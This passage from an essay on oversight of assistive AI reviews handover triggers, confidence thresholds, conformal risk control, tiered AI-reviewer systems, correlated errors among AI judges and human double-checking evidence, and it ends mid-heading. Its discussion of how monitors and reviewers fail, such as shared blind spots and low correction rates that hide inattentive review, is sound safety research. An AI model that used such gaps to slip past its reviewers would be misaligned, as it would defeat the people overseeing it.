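The user comes first in the table because only the user is always there. But the device is meant to serve the user, who rarely wants to spend the day overseeing it. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts when an overseer also relies on the system for another job, as when a manager must both hire the best candidates and prevent unfairness. An insulin user who silences an alarm during a meeting faces a similar conflict. It would be harsh to say that their intentions do not fit the role, since Gaube and colleagues describe the user's aim in the insulin case as staying safe while keeping the mental burden low.

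Users can oversee a device only if they can perceive its alarms and work its controls. In *Diabetes Technology Accessibility in Deaf and Hard of Hearing People With Diabetes*, Litchman, Mirus and colleagues (2025) asked nine people to rate the alarms on two glucose monitors and six insulin pumps from 0 (not accessible) to 5 (fully accessible). The pumps' median scores were 0.5 for sound at full volume, 2 for vibration and 0.7 for light. Three participants who already used a pump and monitor could not hear any alarms once they took out their hearing aids at bedtime. One participant strapped a phone to their chest at night to feel it vibrate.

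According to Hughes and colleagues, three of the same pumps offer sound, vibration and light, with the light coming from a paired phone. But participants found the vibration of one of the three "not long enough and too light," a problem that a list of features would miss. Nine people in one session cannot represent all deaf users, and makers may have improved their devices since the session in May 2024.

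A maker's poor alarm design can also keep people from getting a device at all. Litchman and colleagues cite plans in Colorado, Oregon, Mississippi and New York under Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. These plans cover a glucose monitor only if the user or a carer can hear and view its alerts, so a deaf person who lives alone may go without one.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that people are morally responsible for a risk only if they have causal power, enough knowledge and self-control. A deaf user who sleeps through a beeping alarm doesn't know it went off, so on this view they are not morally responsible for missing it, whether or not they are legally liable.

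Oversight has to be accessible at every step, from noticing a problem to stopping it. Litchman's participants wanted to adjust the strength of vibrations and lights. Blind users need apps that work with a screen reader, but according to Hughes and colleagues, most diabetes apps do not. More intense alarms do not suit everyone. In *Managing Type 1 Diabetes in Neurodiverse Children and Young People* (2026), families reported keeping alarms quiet because of overstimulation and anxiety.

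Users also need to understand the warnings they receive. One woman told Meng and colleagues that a message had advised her to leave an issue to her family, and she stopped without fully understanding why. Controls need the same care, since *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of automated insulin delivery, notes that people with learning disabilities, sensory impairments or limited dexterity may find these systems difficult. A user who presses stop should also get confirmation, in a form they can perceive, that the device has stopped.

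Even a well-designed alarm fails if the danger leaves the user unable to respond. A participant in *Exploring the feasibility and acceptability of Continuous Glucose Monitoring* (2026), a South African study, described sometimes being unable to wake up when glucose was low. Relatives in the house would check the monitor and help. In such cases the second overseer must act without being asked. An app that sends readings to a relative's phone can serve the same purpose at a distance, and one carer in the study of neurodiverse children said such an app had made it possible to sleep again.

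Adult users may not want their parents to monitor them. Several parents in *Transition and Transfer in Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) wanted to follow their adult children's glucose levels by phone, but their children no longer allowed it. If one of those children becomes too unwell to respond to an alarm, the parents will not know unless someone else tells them.

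## When should a decision be passed to another reviewer?

A second overseer can help only if something brings the case to them. In Ana's cascade it was her own doubt, and in an insulin user's home it may be an alarm on a relative's phone. A cascade's designers choose these triggers, and they may choose ones that pass on too few cases or too many. *CoMet* (2026), which tests a way of estimating a model's uncertainty on photographs and questions from blind people, describes the consequences of each mistake. If an app gives a wrong answer with little sign of uncertainty, the user may act on information they cannot easily check. If it declines to answer although the photograph was good enough, the user has to take another one or find someone to ask.

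### What can trigger a handover

The simplest trigger is the user's own request. It leaves the user in charge and adds no further review when they are content with the answer. But Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study of people who supervise AI agents, found that users can intervene meaningfully only if they have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. A blind user lacks that visibility when the AI misreads a label. A request should always be enough to bring in another reviewer, but the cascade also needs a trigger that works when the user suspects nothing.

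A device can pass a case to another reviewer when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. This takes little extra computation because the software can produce a confidence score with each answer. However, it misses some of the worst errors, for reasons discussed below.

Designers can instead look at what would happen if the answer were wrong. Some high-stakes decisions are reversible. If an app misreads a bank balance, the user can check it again the next day, and a reviewer can correct the reading later. But a user who swallows the wrong tablet can't undo it. Irreversible decisions need review before the user acts, even if the wait is tedious, while later spot checks may be enough for many reversible ones.

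*Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when AI-written exercise and rehabilitation advice needs further review. Before launch, a service sorts possible recommendations into those it can release with standard safeguards, those a clinician or exercise professional must confirm, and those that call for escalation or referral. The category depends on the bodily risk, the clinical ambiguity, the user's vulnerability and how likely the user is to act on the advice directly. Nobody has yet tested where the boundaries between categories should lie. "Vulnerability" also needs a careful definition, since a rule that counted every disabled user as vulnerable would send all their questions to a professional.

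A fixed list of decisions that must be passed on removes the need to judge each case individually. In Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, a medical AI system takes a patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. It drafts a diagnosis and a plan, and a physician revises both, however confident the system is. Such a list is easy to explain and audit, but the device must still recognise when a case is on it. An app that mistakes a bottle of heart tablets for vitamins would not apply a rule about prescription medicines. A list can also cover too much, and the rule on safety-critical passages in Jerry and colleagues' design for medication instructions may do so.

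The remaining trigger is disagreement between checks. The app might read two photographs of the same bottle, or compare its reading with the user's prescription record, and pass the decision to a person if the results differ. This can catch an error that the model made with complete confidence, but it fails when both checks are wrong in the same way.

Each handover adds risk. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* describes hand-offs as some of the highest-risk moments in health care. A remote assistant who receives only the words "check this dose" may look at the wrong bottle, so the app should send the photograph and the user's original question with the case. The designer also has to decide what happens if no reviewer responds. At the least, the app should tell the user that no one has confirmed the answer.

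### Why confidence alone fails

A confidence threshold works if wrong answers come with low scores, but wrong answers to questions about pictures often do not. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) notes that even strong models often guess confidently, which hinders uses such as assistance for visually impaired people.

*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models on questions about images as visibility got worse. Of the four models that stated a confidence, three gave nearly the same figure on the identification task however poor the visibility. The fourth and largest lowered its stated confidence to 0.61, but its internal score stayed at 0.84. With a threshold of 0.7, a typical case would have gone to a person based on the stated confidence but been released based on the internal score. Larger models may do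 better, and the paper calls for a larger study to test this.

The problem affects text as well as pictures. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six openly available language models on tasks such as answering questions and picking names out of text. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, but their error ranged from 3% on the easiest dataset to 80% on the hardest. The models were most overconfident on the tasks where they were most often wrong, so a confidence threshold gives the least protection on those tasks.

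Telling a model to be more careful is an imprecise remedy. *Dr. No* (2026) reports a test in which a model was instructed to reply "unanswerable" if the image could not support an answer. The model recognised many more unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones collapsed. A blind user would then have to retake many more photographs and call other people much more often.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

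In selective prediction, a model answers some questions and leaves the rest unanswered. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk as its average error on those answers. A stricter threshold can reduce the risk, but the model then answers fewer questions. In a cascade, the questions the model leaves unanswered go to the next layer.

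Kotte's paper studies conformal risk control, a way of choosing the threshold from examples with known answers. The software records the model's score and error on each example. It starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step, each time calculating the error rate among the answers that would get through and adding a margin for chance. It stops when the total exceeds the target and keeps the last threshold that met it. If future cases resemble the examples, this procedure has a small chance, which Kotte set at 10%, of choosing a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target.

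In the simplest version, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where *n* is the number of examples that get through and *δ* is the permitted chance of failure. With 500 examples and *δ* = 0.1, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points, so a target of 10% requires an observed error rate of 4.5% or less. For a target of 1%, which a medicine reader might well need, even a flawless run would have to include about 15,000 examples. A sharper formula in the same paper brings this down to about 700, still a lot of pill bottles for someone to photograph and label.

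No formula can rescue a model that is wrong too often. If the model's error rate is *μ* and the target is *α*, the system must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of its answers. Suppose 346 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, which was the rate for questions about text in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' diary study, and the target is 10%. A perfect score would place every wrong answer below every right one. The system would still have to withhold about 273 answers, leaving 73 wrong ones among 727. Real scores are imperfect, so some right answers would go too. At strict targets, the best method in Kotte's comparison could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. The six models are small or ageing, and stronger ones would start from fewer errors.

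For assistive devices, the weak point is the condition that future cases must resemble the examples. When Kotte moved thresholds to new datasets on which the models' error exceeded the target, the error among released answers also exceeded it in 14 of 16 transfers. A maker that sets its threshold on sharp photographs of flat boxes has no guarantee for a blurry photograph of a curved bottle. A monitor that received the correct answer to every case avoided this mistake by certifying none of the 16 transfers, but an app that reads labels for a blind person seldom receives the correct text.

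The guarantee also holds only on average, so an app could meet its target across all users and still fail far more often for someone with a hand tremor, whose photographs are usually blurred.

### Taking the reviewer into account

Selective prediction is based only on how likely the model is to be wrong. A related method, learning to defer, also takes into account who would receive the case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) explains that standard versions of this method train the model and the deferral rule together on a fixed set of labelled examples. The rule can then favour handing over cases where the person is likely to do better than the model. If a photograph is too blurred for anyone to read, for example, the app should ask for a new one instead of calling an assistant.

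These methods often assume that the reviewer is always available and always performs equally well. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* drops the first assumption and makes the penalty for passing on a case depend on how busy the reviewers are. Its system learns from their replies, which arrive late and only for the cases it passed on, so it can't learn from the wrong answers it released. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops the second assumption and changes the rule for passing on cases as the reviewer's workload builds up. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) warns of further risks, including error rates that differ between groups of people and unclear accountability when a model and a person share a decision.

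An invented example shows why the workload matters. An app gives 1,000 answers, of which 30 are wrong. A filter flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, so a human reviews 121 answers, 24 wrong and 97 right. The human catches 90% of the wrong ones and doesn't change the right ones. About 8 errors remain, 6 missed by the filter and about 2 by the human.

The maker then tightens the filter so that it flags 95% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones.

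| Filter | Answers sent to the human | Human's catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 121 | 90% | about 8 |
| Stricter | about 417 | 90% | about 4 |
| Stricter, with an overloaded human | about 417 | 70% | about 10 |

If the human keeps up, the stricter filter halves the remaining errors at the price of nearly 300 extra reviews, or about 73 for each additional error removed. If the load cuts the catch rate to 70%, the extra work makes the result worse than before. The number of errors left is

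$$30 \times (1 - f \times c),$$

where *f* is the share of wrong answers that the filter flags and *c* is the share of those that the human catches. The stricter filter pays off only while the human catches more than about 76%. That may be hard to sustain, because only one in 15 of the flagged answers is now wrong, compared with one in five under the original filter.

### A feeding robot that asks for help

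When the user is the reviewer, the extra work falls on the person the device is supposed to help. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) factored this extra work into the escalation rule of a robot that picks up food for people who cannot feed themselves. The robot can choose one of six ways to pick up a piece of food, or ask the user which to use.

For each piece, the software estimates how well each method would work and how uncertain that estimate is. It compares a pessimistic estimate for the top-rated method with an optimistic estimate for the second-best. If the second-best method could turn out better by more than a threshold, the robot asks a question. The threshold rises with the predicted burden of another question, which depends on the kind of question and on what the robot has asked recently.

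To predict the burden, Banerjee and colleagues had people answer a simulated robot's questions, often while doing another task. The participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without limitations. The first two groups reported a slightly heavier workload than the third (0.40 versus 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1).

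A real feeding robot then used the rule in a test with 19 people, with banana, carrot and melon as the foods. It achieved 26% higher success than a robot that never asked, and added 47% less workload than one that always asked. This is direct evidence that a well-chosen trigger can make an assistive device more reliable without constant interruptions. However, only one of the 19 people had a severe mobility limitation, and the method assumes that users know the best way to pick up each food.

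A simulation in the same paper had less reassuring results. With workload predictions from people without limitations, the robot had an average task score of 0.67, close to the 0.73 of a robot that always asked. With predictions from the people with limitations and the therapists, it asked less often, which spared disabled users questions but lost most of the benefit of asking. Its score fell to 0.34, barely above the 0.29 of a robot that never asked. Some people would rather answer a question than deal with repeated failed attempts to pick up food, so users should be able to set the balance themselves.

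### Tiered Agentic Oversight

*Tiered Agentic Oversight*, by Kim and colleagues, describes a healthcare system that combines several triggers and places AI reviewers before human ones. In one example, a doctor has prescribed the wrong medication to a patient on dialysis and wants help with an apology. A recruiting agent lists the experts the case needs, here a pharmacist, an internal medicine physician and an expert in ethics or risk management, each played by a language model. A routing agent then assigns each role to one of three tiers, for initial screening, specialist review or expert consultation, and the case goes to the lowest tier in use.

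Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasoning and a yes-or-no flag for escalation. The case is due to move up if any agent in the tier raises the flag or if the tier jointly decides to escalate. The agents are instructed to escalate if they are unsure or if the case is high-risk, complex or needs other expertise. They weigh these reasons themselves, with no fixed cut-off for risk or confidence.

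The next tier can accept the case or refuse it. In the experiments, the second tier accepted 85% of the cases escalated to it, and the third accepted 70%. After a refusal, the case returns to the lower tier with feedback. Refusals save the higher tiers work, but a mistaken refusal leaves a real danger with the reviewers least equipped to deal with it. At the end, another agent writes the final assessment from all the opinions. In the dialysis case, the two lower tiers rated the risk high, and the final assessment raised it to critical, with advice to investigate the error immediately.

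The system can also request human review, and it often did so when the agents were more confident. Kim and colleagues found that answers with confidence above about 0.90 mostly concerned cases that the system rated as high or critical risk. The high stakes probably prompted many of these requests.

The system did best on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it led the next-best method by 0.7 to 4.9 points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages, though the smallest lead was well within the margin of error. It was also slow, averaging 19 seconds per case in a sample run on a faster model, compared with under four seconds for a single model. That delay would be too long for someone crossing a road, though acceptable for someone reading a label.

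Removing the first tier did the most harm. That tier had three agents and the top tier only one, so part of the difference may come from removing more agents. But another test also suggests that the first tier is especially important. Placing the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while placing the weakest there made the system less safe.

Six doctors took part in the clinician study and judged 20 triage scenarios, though a later passage in the same appendix mentions five raters. The system alone got 8 of the 20 right (40%). With the doctors' feedback it got 12 right (60%), which left eight cases wrong after every layer of review. The doctors on their own averaged 51.8%. Their feedback corrected four cases and made no correct answer wrong. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because if feedback were equally likely to help or harm, four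 changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight.

The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed a human. They agreed poorly on whether the system's recommendation was appropriate, and not at all on how much they trusted it to have handled the risks. If experts differ this much, a designer will struggle to find a reliable standard for tuning the triggers.

Newer models have superseded all those that Kim and colleagues tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and the study tested no assistive devices. Its results support the idea of tiers with mixed triggers but cannot show how many errors such a system would remove from a label reader or captioning app.

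### Cheaper models first, and autonomy in stages

Later proposals try to make tiered review affordable. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes that cheap models sort the cases, mid-range models screen them, and the most capable models judge only the ambiguous or risky ones. Humans would see the cases that remained unresolved or carried high stakes. This design is meant to spare human reviewers the many false alarms that a mid-range model produces.

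The proposal includes useful measures, such as the share of escalations that needed a higher tier and the time a human spends on each case. In the invented example above, the first measure would be 20% for the original filter and 7% for the stricter one. But Zabolotnii and colleagues present a concept without a trial, and their order of models is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that the first tier needs the strongest models. When a weak first model wrongly clears a case, no later reviewer sees it. In the invented example, six of the eight errors left by the original filter arose this way.

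Several proposals would also reduce human review as a system is shown to be reliable. Zabolotnii and colleagues describe three levels, in which the system first only raises alerts, then makes recommendations that humans review, and finally acts within narrow limits. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has four stages and ties progress to demonstrated reliability. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) applies a similar scale to medical agents. At its top level, the agent runs a whole clinical process and calls a human only for exceptions. The paper found no current system that fully reached this level.

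*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) grants autonomy one skill at a time. At first, a supervisor reviews every output. The agent can gain more autonomy when few outputs in a run need correction, provided a human explicitly authorises the change. For example, a label-reading tool could eventually read out expiry dates unchecked while its dose readings still went to a human.

*The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped looking, so it treats the reviewer's attention as something to measure. The problem is worse with assistive devices, because a blind user who cannot see the errors will make few corrections, and that record would then justify less review. The device's maker would need to have a sample of answers checked independently, including answers that nobody questioned.

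### When AI reviewers share the same blind spots

Adding tiers of AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes from the system they review. Kim and colleagues list correlated errors as a limitation of their system, especially when its agents run on the same underlying model. Their evaluation had a similar weakness, because AI models graded the answers on two of the five benchmarks.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how large the overlap is. They gave 15 openly available models the same true and false claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong on a share

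$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

of the false claims. Take error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors were independent, both models would accept only 0.5% of false claims. If the better model's errors were all among the other's, the figure would be 5%. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the study found for the models' written answers, it is 2.1%, or four times what a designer would expect from independent checks.

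In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The test sets contained many false claims, so the share should be lower for a device that is usually right. Still, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

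Taking the AI reviewer from another developer did little to stop both models from accepting the same false claim in Gorbett and colleagues' data. When they used simple classifiers to read the models' internal signals, pairing different families reduced the correlation between errors. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its origin. There is still some reason to use different developers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that models from the same family often share gaps in their knowledge, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges marked wrong answers as right when they made the same mistake themselves, especially for models from the same provider.

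Even passing a decision to a different kind of software may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised scoring models as graders of written work. The language models repeated nearly all of one scoring model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought little improvement.

A device can expose some shared errors by asking opposite questions. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, a model agrees that 61 is smaller than 72 and separately agrees that it is larger. One of those answers must be wrong, which is clear even without knowing the right one. A label reader could ask each model whether the strength is 100 mg and, separately, whether it is 200 mg. If either model said yes to both, the device would send the case to a person. But if the label says 100 mg and both models accept 200 mg and reject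 100 mg, the device would miss the error because their answers are consistent and agree with each other.

Checking an answer against different evidence is a better safeguard than using a different model, because a barcode or prescription record could show that a reading of 200 mg is wrong even if every model misread the label in the same way.

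## Does adding a human reviewer catch more errors?

When there is no barcode or prescription record to check an answer against, a device's maker may rely on a person to catch the software's errors. People have information that a model lacks. But two people can overlook the same error, or each can check less carefully because the other is checking too.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose one reviewer misses 20% of wrong outputs, and a second reviewer who checks everything again also misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the wrong outputs. Independence means the second reviewer is just as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. In practice, the errors that get past the first reviewer tend to be hard to spot, such as a misread smudged digit, and the second reviewer may not expect to find any errors.

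Engineers who estimate risks at nuclear power plants have a way to correct for this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* by Swain and Guttmann, which appeared as a draft in 1980. Their method, THERP, raises the second person's failure rate when the first person has already failed. If *N* is the second person's usual miss rate, their miss rate after a first miss is

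$$\frac{1+6N}{7}\ \text{(moderate dependence)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1+N}{2}\ \text{(high dependence)}.$$

If each reviewer usually misses 20% of errors, the formulas predict that the second reviewer will miss 31% of the errors the first one missed under moderate dependence, and 60% under high dependence. The pair therefore misses about 6% of all errors under moderate dependence (0.2 × 0.31) and 12% under high dependence (0.2 × 0.6). Under complete dependence, the pair misses 20%, the same as one reviewer alone.

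Swain and Guttmann chose the formulas to give believable results and called the values interim. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that THERP's fixed levels do not consistently cover the possible range of dependence. The 6% and 12% figures are best read as illustrations of how quickly the benefit shrinks.

A second reviewer can also help less if each reviewer makes less effort because the other is there. If each then misses 45% of errors, the pair misses 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, even if their misses are independent. That is no better than one careful reviewer who misses 20%, and it costs twice as much.

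Two reviewers also stop more of the correct outputs than one does. If each stops 5% of them and either can block an output, together they stop 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Other rules for combining the two opinions give different results. The table is based on 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong, and reviewers who work independently with the same rates as above.

| Rule | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers stopped |
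|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6 | about 49 |
| Two reviewers, either can stop an answer | about 1 | about 95 |
| Two reviewers, both must object | about 11 | about 2 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | about 3 | about 7 |

If either reviewer can stop an answer, adding the second catches about 5 more errors but also stops about 46 more correct answers. Requiring both to object nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more errors than one reviewer would alone. Having a third person settle disagreements catches more errors than a single reviewer, with fewer false alarms, and requires that person for only about 100 of the 1,000 answers. However, the third person never sees an error that the first two both missed, so this rule also works less well if those two tend to miss the same errors.

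Real miss rates vary a great deal. The handbook assumes that someone checking routine work misses 10% of errors with a written checklist and 20% without one. For a one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice, it assumes 5%, because the checker is more alert. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data from power plants, so they relied on their experience in weapons production and on studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worst when 1% of items or fewer were defective, when they only looked on, and when they had to watch for several kinds of defect. A person monitoring an accurate label-reading app works under all three conditions.

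Additional reviewers catch fewer and fewer new errors. In an experiment the handbook describes, experienced inspectors from an electronics plant found 45% of defects in a first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. Independent inspections at the same rate would have found 70% after two rounds and 83% after three, rather than the actual 60% and 75%. Inspectors found essentially nothing new after the sixth round. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume that a second checker of a routine task misses half of what the first one missed, and to give no credit for a third.

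### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Research on this practice is the closest large body of evidence to Ana's problem with her tablets, and the results are surprisingly discouraging.

Westbrook and colleagues, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. They classed a double-check as independent if the second nurse worked out the answer alone, and as primed if the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by saying what the dose should be. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses almost always did one, but 92.5% of the checks were primed and only 36 (1%) were independent.

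For those doses, the double-check made no significant difference. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a full double-check than without one, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. This is evidence against primed checks, but the study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work.

The other 1,577 doses did not require a double-check, but nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, and the errors that remained were less severe. Nurses may concentrate better on a check they have asked for, or the nurses who ask may be more careful anyway, which an observational study cannot rule out. If asking for a check does improve it, a user who asks a remote assistant about one puzzling label may get a better check than a user whose service sends every label to a person, but users can ask only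 when something seems wrong.

Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. If a call to confirm a medicine label took as long, someone who made three a day would spend more than two hours a week on these calls.

The wider literature is limited. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*, found 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality and none measured harm to patients. In the largest trial, of 129,234 doses on three wards for older people, double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. But the trial relied partly on staff to report their own errors, and error rates fell on all the wards while it ran. In a trial with insulin, the apparent benefit was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the same nurse giving many injections.

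In the most informative trial, researchers gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors, a wrong drug and a wrong dose. With double-checking, 100% caught the wrong drug and 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 54% and 9% with single checking. The comparison is imperfect because the double-check group handled insulin and the other group a sedative, and nurses may be warier of insulin. Even with double-checking, two thirds missed the wrong dose, the same kind of error that Ana's app made.

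The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient safety organisation, responded to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. It agreed that good studies are lacking but defended selective use of independent checks. Both positions fit the data, because a shortage of good studies is a poor reason either to abandon independent checks or to require them everywhere.

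Simulations give some idea of what goes wrong during a check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have intercepted 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the faulty step together without noticing the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff typically performed only one of the seven items of the double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the item checked most often.

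Sometimes the reviewer doesn't actually check the work. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) describes a South African study of intensive care units where nurses carried a medicine's label away from the bedside and asked a colleague to sign it. The colleague signed without looking at the drug, the chart or the patient. The NRC handbook describes a similar case at an assembly plant, where an inspector was supposed to look up how tightly to fasten a part and then watch the assembler do it. Instead he asked the assembler, a friend, for the right value. The assembler then looked at the inspector, not at the meter on his wrench, while he tightened the part, and stopped when the inspector said "OK, that's it." An analyst who assumed this check caught 90% of errors would have underestimated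 the failure rate by a factor of ten.

Records of reported errors can also mislead in the other direction, by making double-checking look more effective than it is. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units which double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked everything. But units with no double-check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything, which is hard to explain if the checks were preventing the errors. The selective units may have had sicker babies or been more willing to report mistakes.

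A remote assistant who reads a label has some advantages over a nurse, because the assistant has only one short task, isn't caring for a ward of patients, and doesn't risk offending a colleague. But the assistant can be primed just as a nurse can. If a user asks "The app says 200 mg, is that right?", the assistant hears the app's answer before looking at the bottle, so the check is no longer independent.

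### When each relies on the other

Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because others share it. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) tested for it by having people monitor an automated system while doing other work. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner checked the system less often than those who were solely responsible for it. Cymek warns that two people will notice no more than one would if both neglect the monitoring.

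People can also miss more errors when their partner is a robot. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half checked boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. Late in the session, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, while those working with the robot found 3.3, so they missed about 34% of them, compared with 16% for people working alone.

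The two groups spent about the same time on the boards and looked over about the same area, but those with the robot seem to have taken in less of what they looked at. Logging how long reviewers spend on each case may therefore not show that they are attentive. The experiment was small, though. The robot had also found most of the other defects, so a person and robot together may still have missed fewer than a person alone.

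Pilots who trust automation too much can make omission errors, where they fail to react to a problem because the automation gave no warning, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from it. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft alone with students in crews of two. The crews made both kinds of error as often as the students flying alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) tested professional pilots, and again a second crew member did not solve the problem.

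Both errors can occur with assistive technology. Acting on an AI's misreading of a label is a commission error, and the training result suggests that a warning about automation bias could help reviewers avoid it. If a fall detector misses a fall, a relative who trusts it and doesn't visit makes an omission error. Adding a second relative to the app may not help, since both are waiting for the same alert. However, the studies used laboratory tasks with strangers or colleagues, and people may watch over a family member more carefully than the participants monitored their tasks.

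Swain and Guttmann call it a misconception that people who know their work will be checked become so careless that the check does more harm than good. If a checker catches 90% of errors, the person doing the work would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit, and Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case. When two people share the same monitoring task, a smaller decline cancels the benefit of the second person: each person's miss rate would only have to rise from 20% to about 45%. An AI model does not make more errors because a person will check its output, but its maker might release a feature before it is accurate enough, believing that the reviewers will catch the errors.

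### Why second reading works in breast screening

An extra reader does help in breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements. Taylor and Potts (2008) combined the available studies in *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography* and found that double reading detected roughly 10% more cancers than single reading. Programmes that settled disagreements by arbitration also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The last row of the table above would lead one to expect this combination of more true alarms and fewer false ones.

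Conditions for a second check are much better in screening than on a hospital ward. Both readers are trained for this one task and look at the same stored image, and neither has a patient waiting for an injection. The second reader can work without knowing what the first decided. The programme also finds out about many of its misses through interval cancers, which are diagnosed when women develop symptoms between screening rounds.

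The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need two readers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with low and medium scores, and two read those with the highest scores. *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the MASAI Trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reported 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. False-positive rates were similar, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

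The final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026, compared interval cancers over two years, because finding more cancers does not by itself prove that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was no worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

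MASAI removed a human reading from most cases and kept two for the riskiest, so it did not test adding a person to an AI system. Its success supports cascades that use reviewers' time selectively, provided the first filter is good. Wrong suggestions misled the 27 radiologists in the earlier experiment, but MASAI's results suggest that the benefits can outweigh this harm if the software is right often enough.

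Reading a photographed document or label is the assistive task most like screening, because two people can read the same picture separately before anyone acts on it. But mammograms follow a fixed procedure, while users photograph all kinds of objects, in poor light and from odd angles. A maker would also have to arrange its own follow-up, since no registry records misread labels. A second reading of captions during a conversation would usually come too late to be useful.

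### People who check AI

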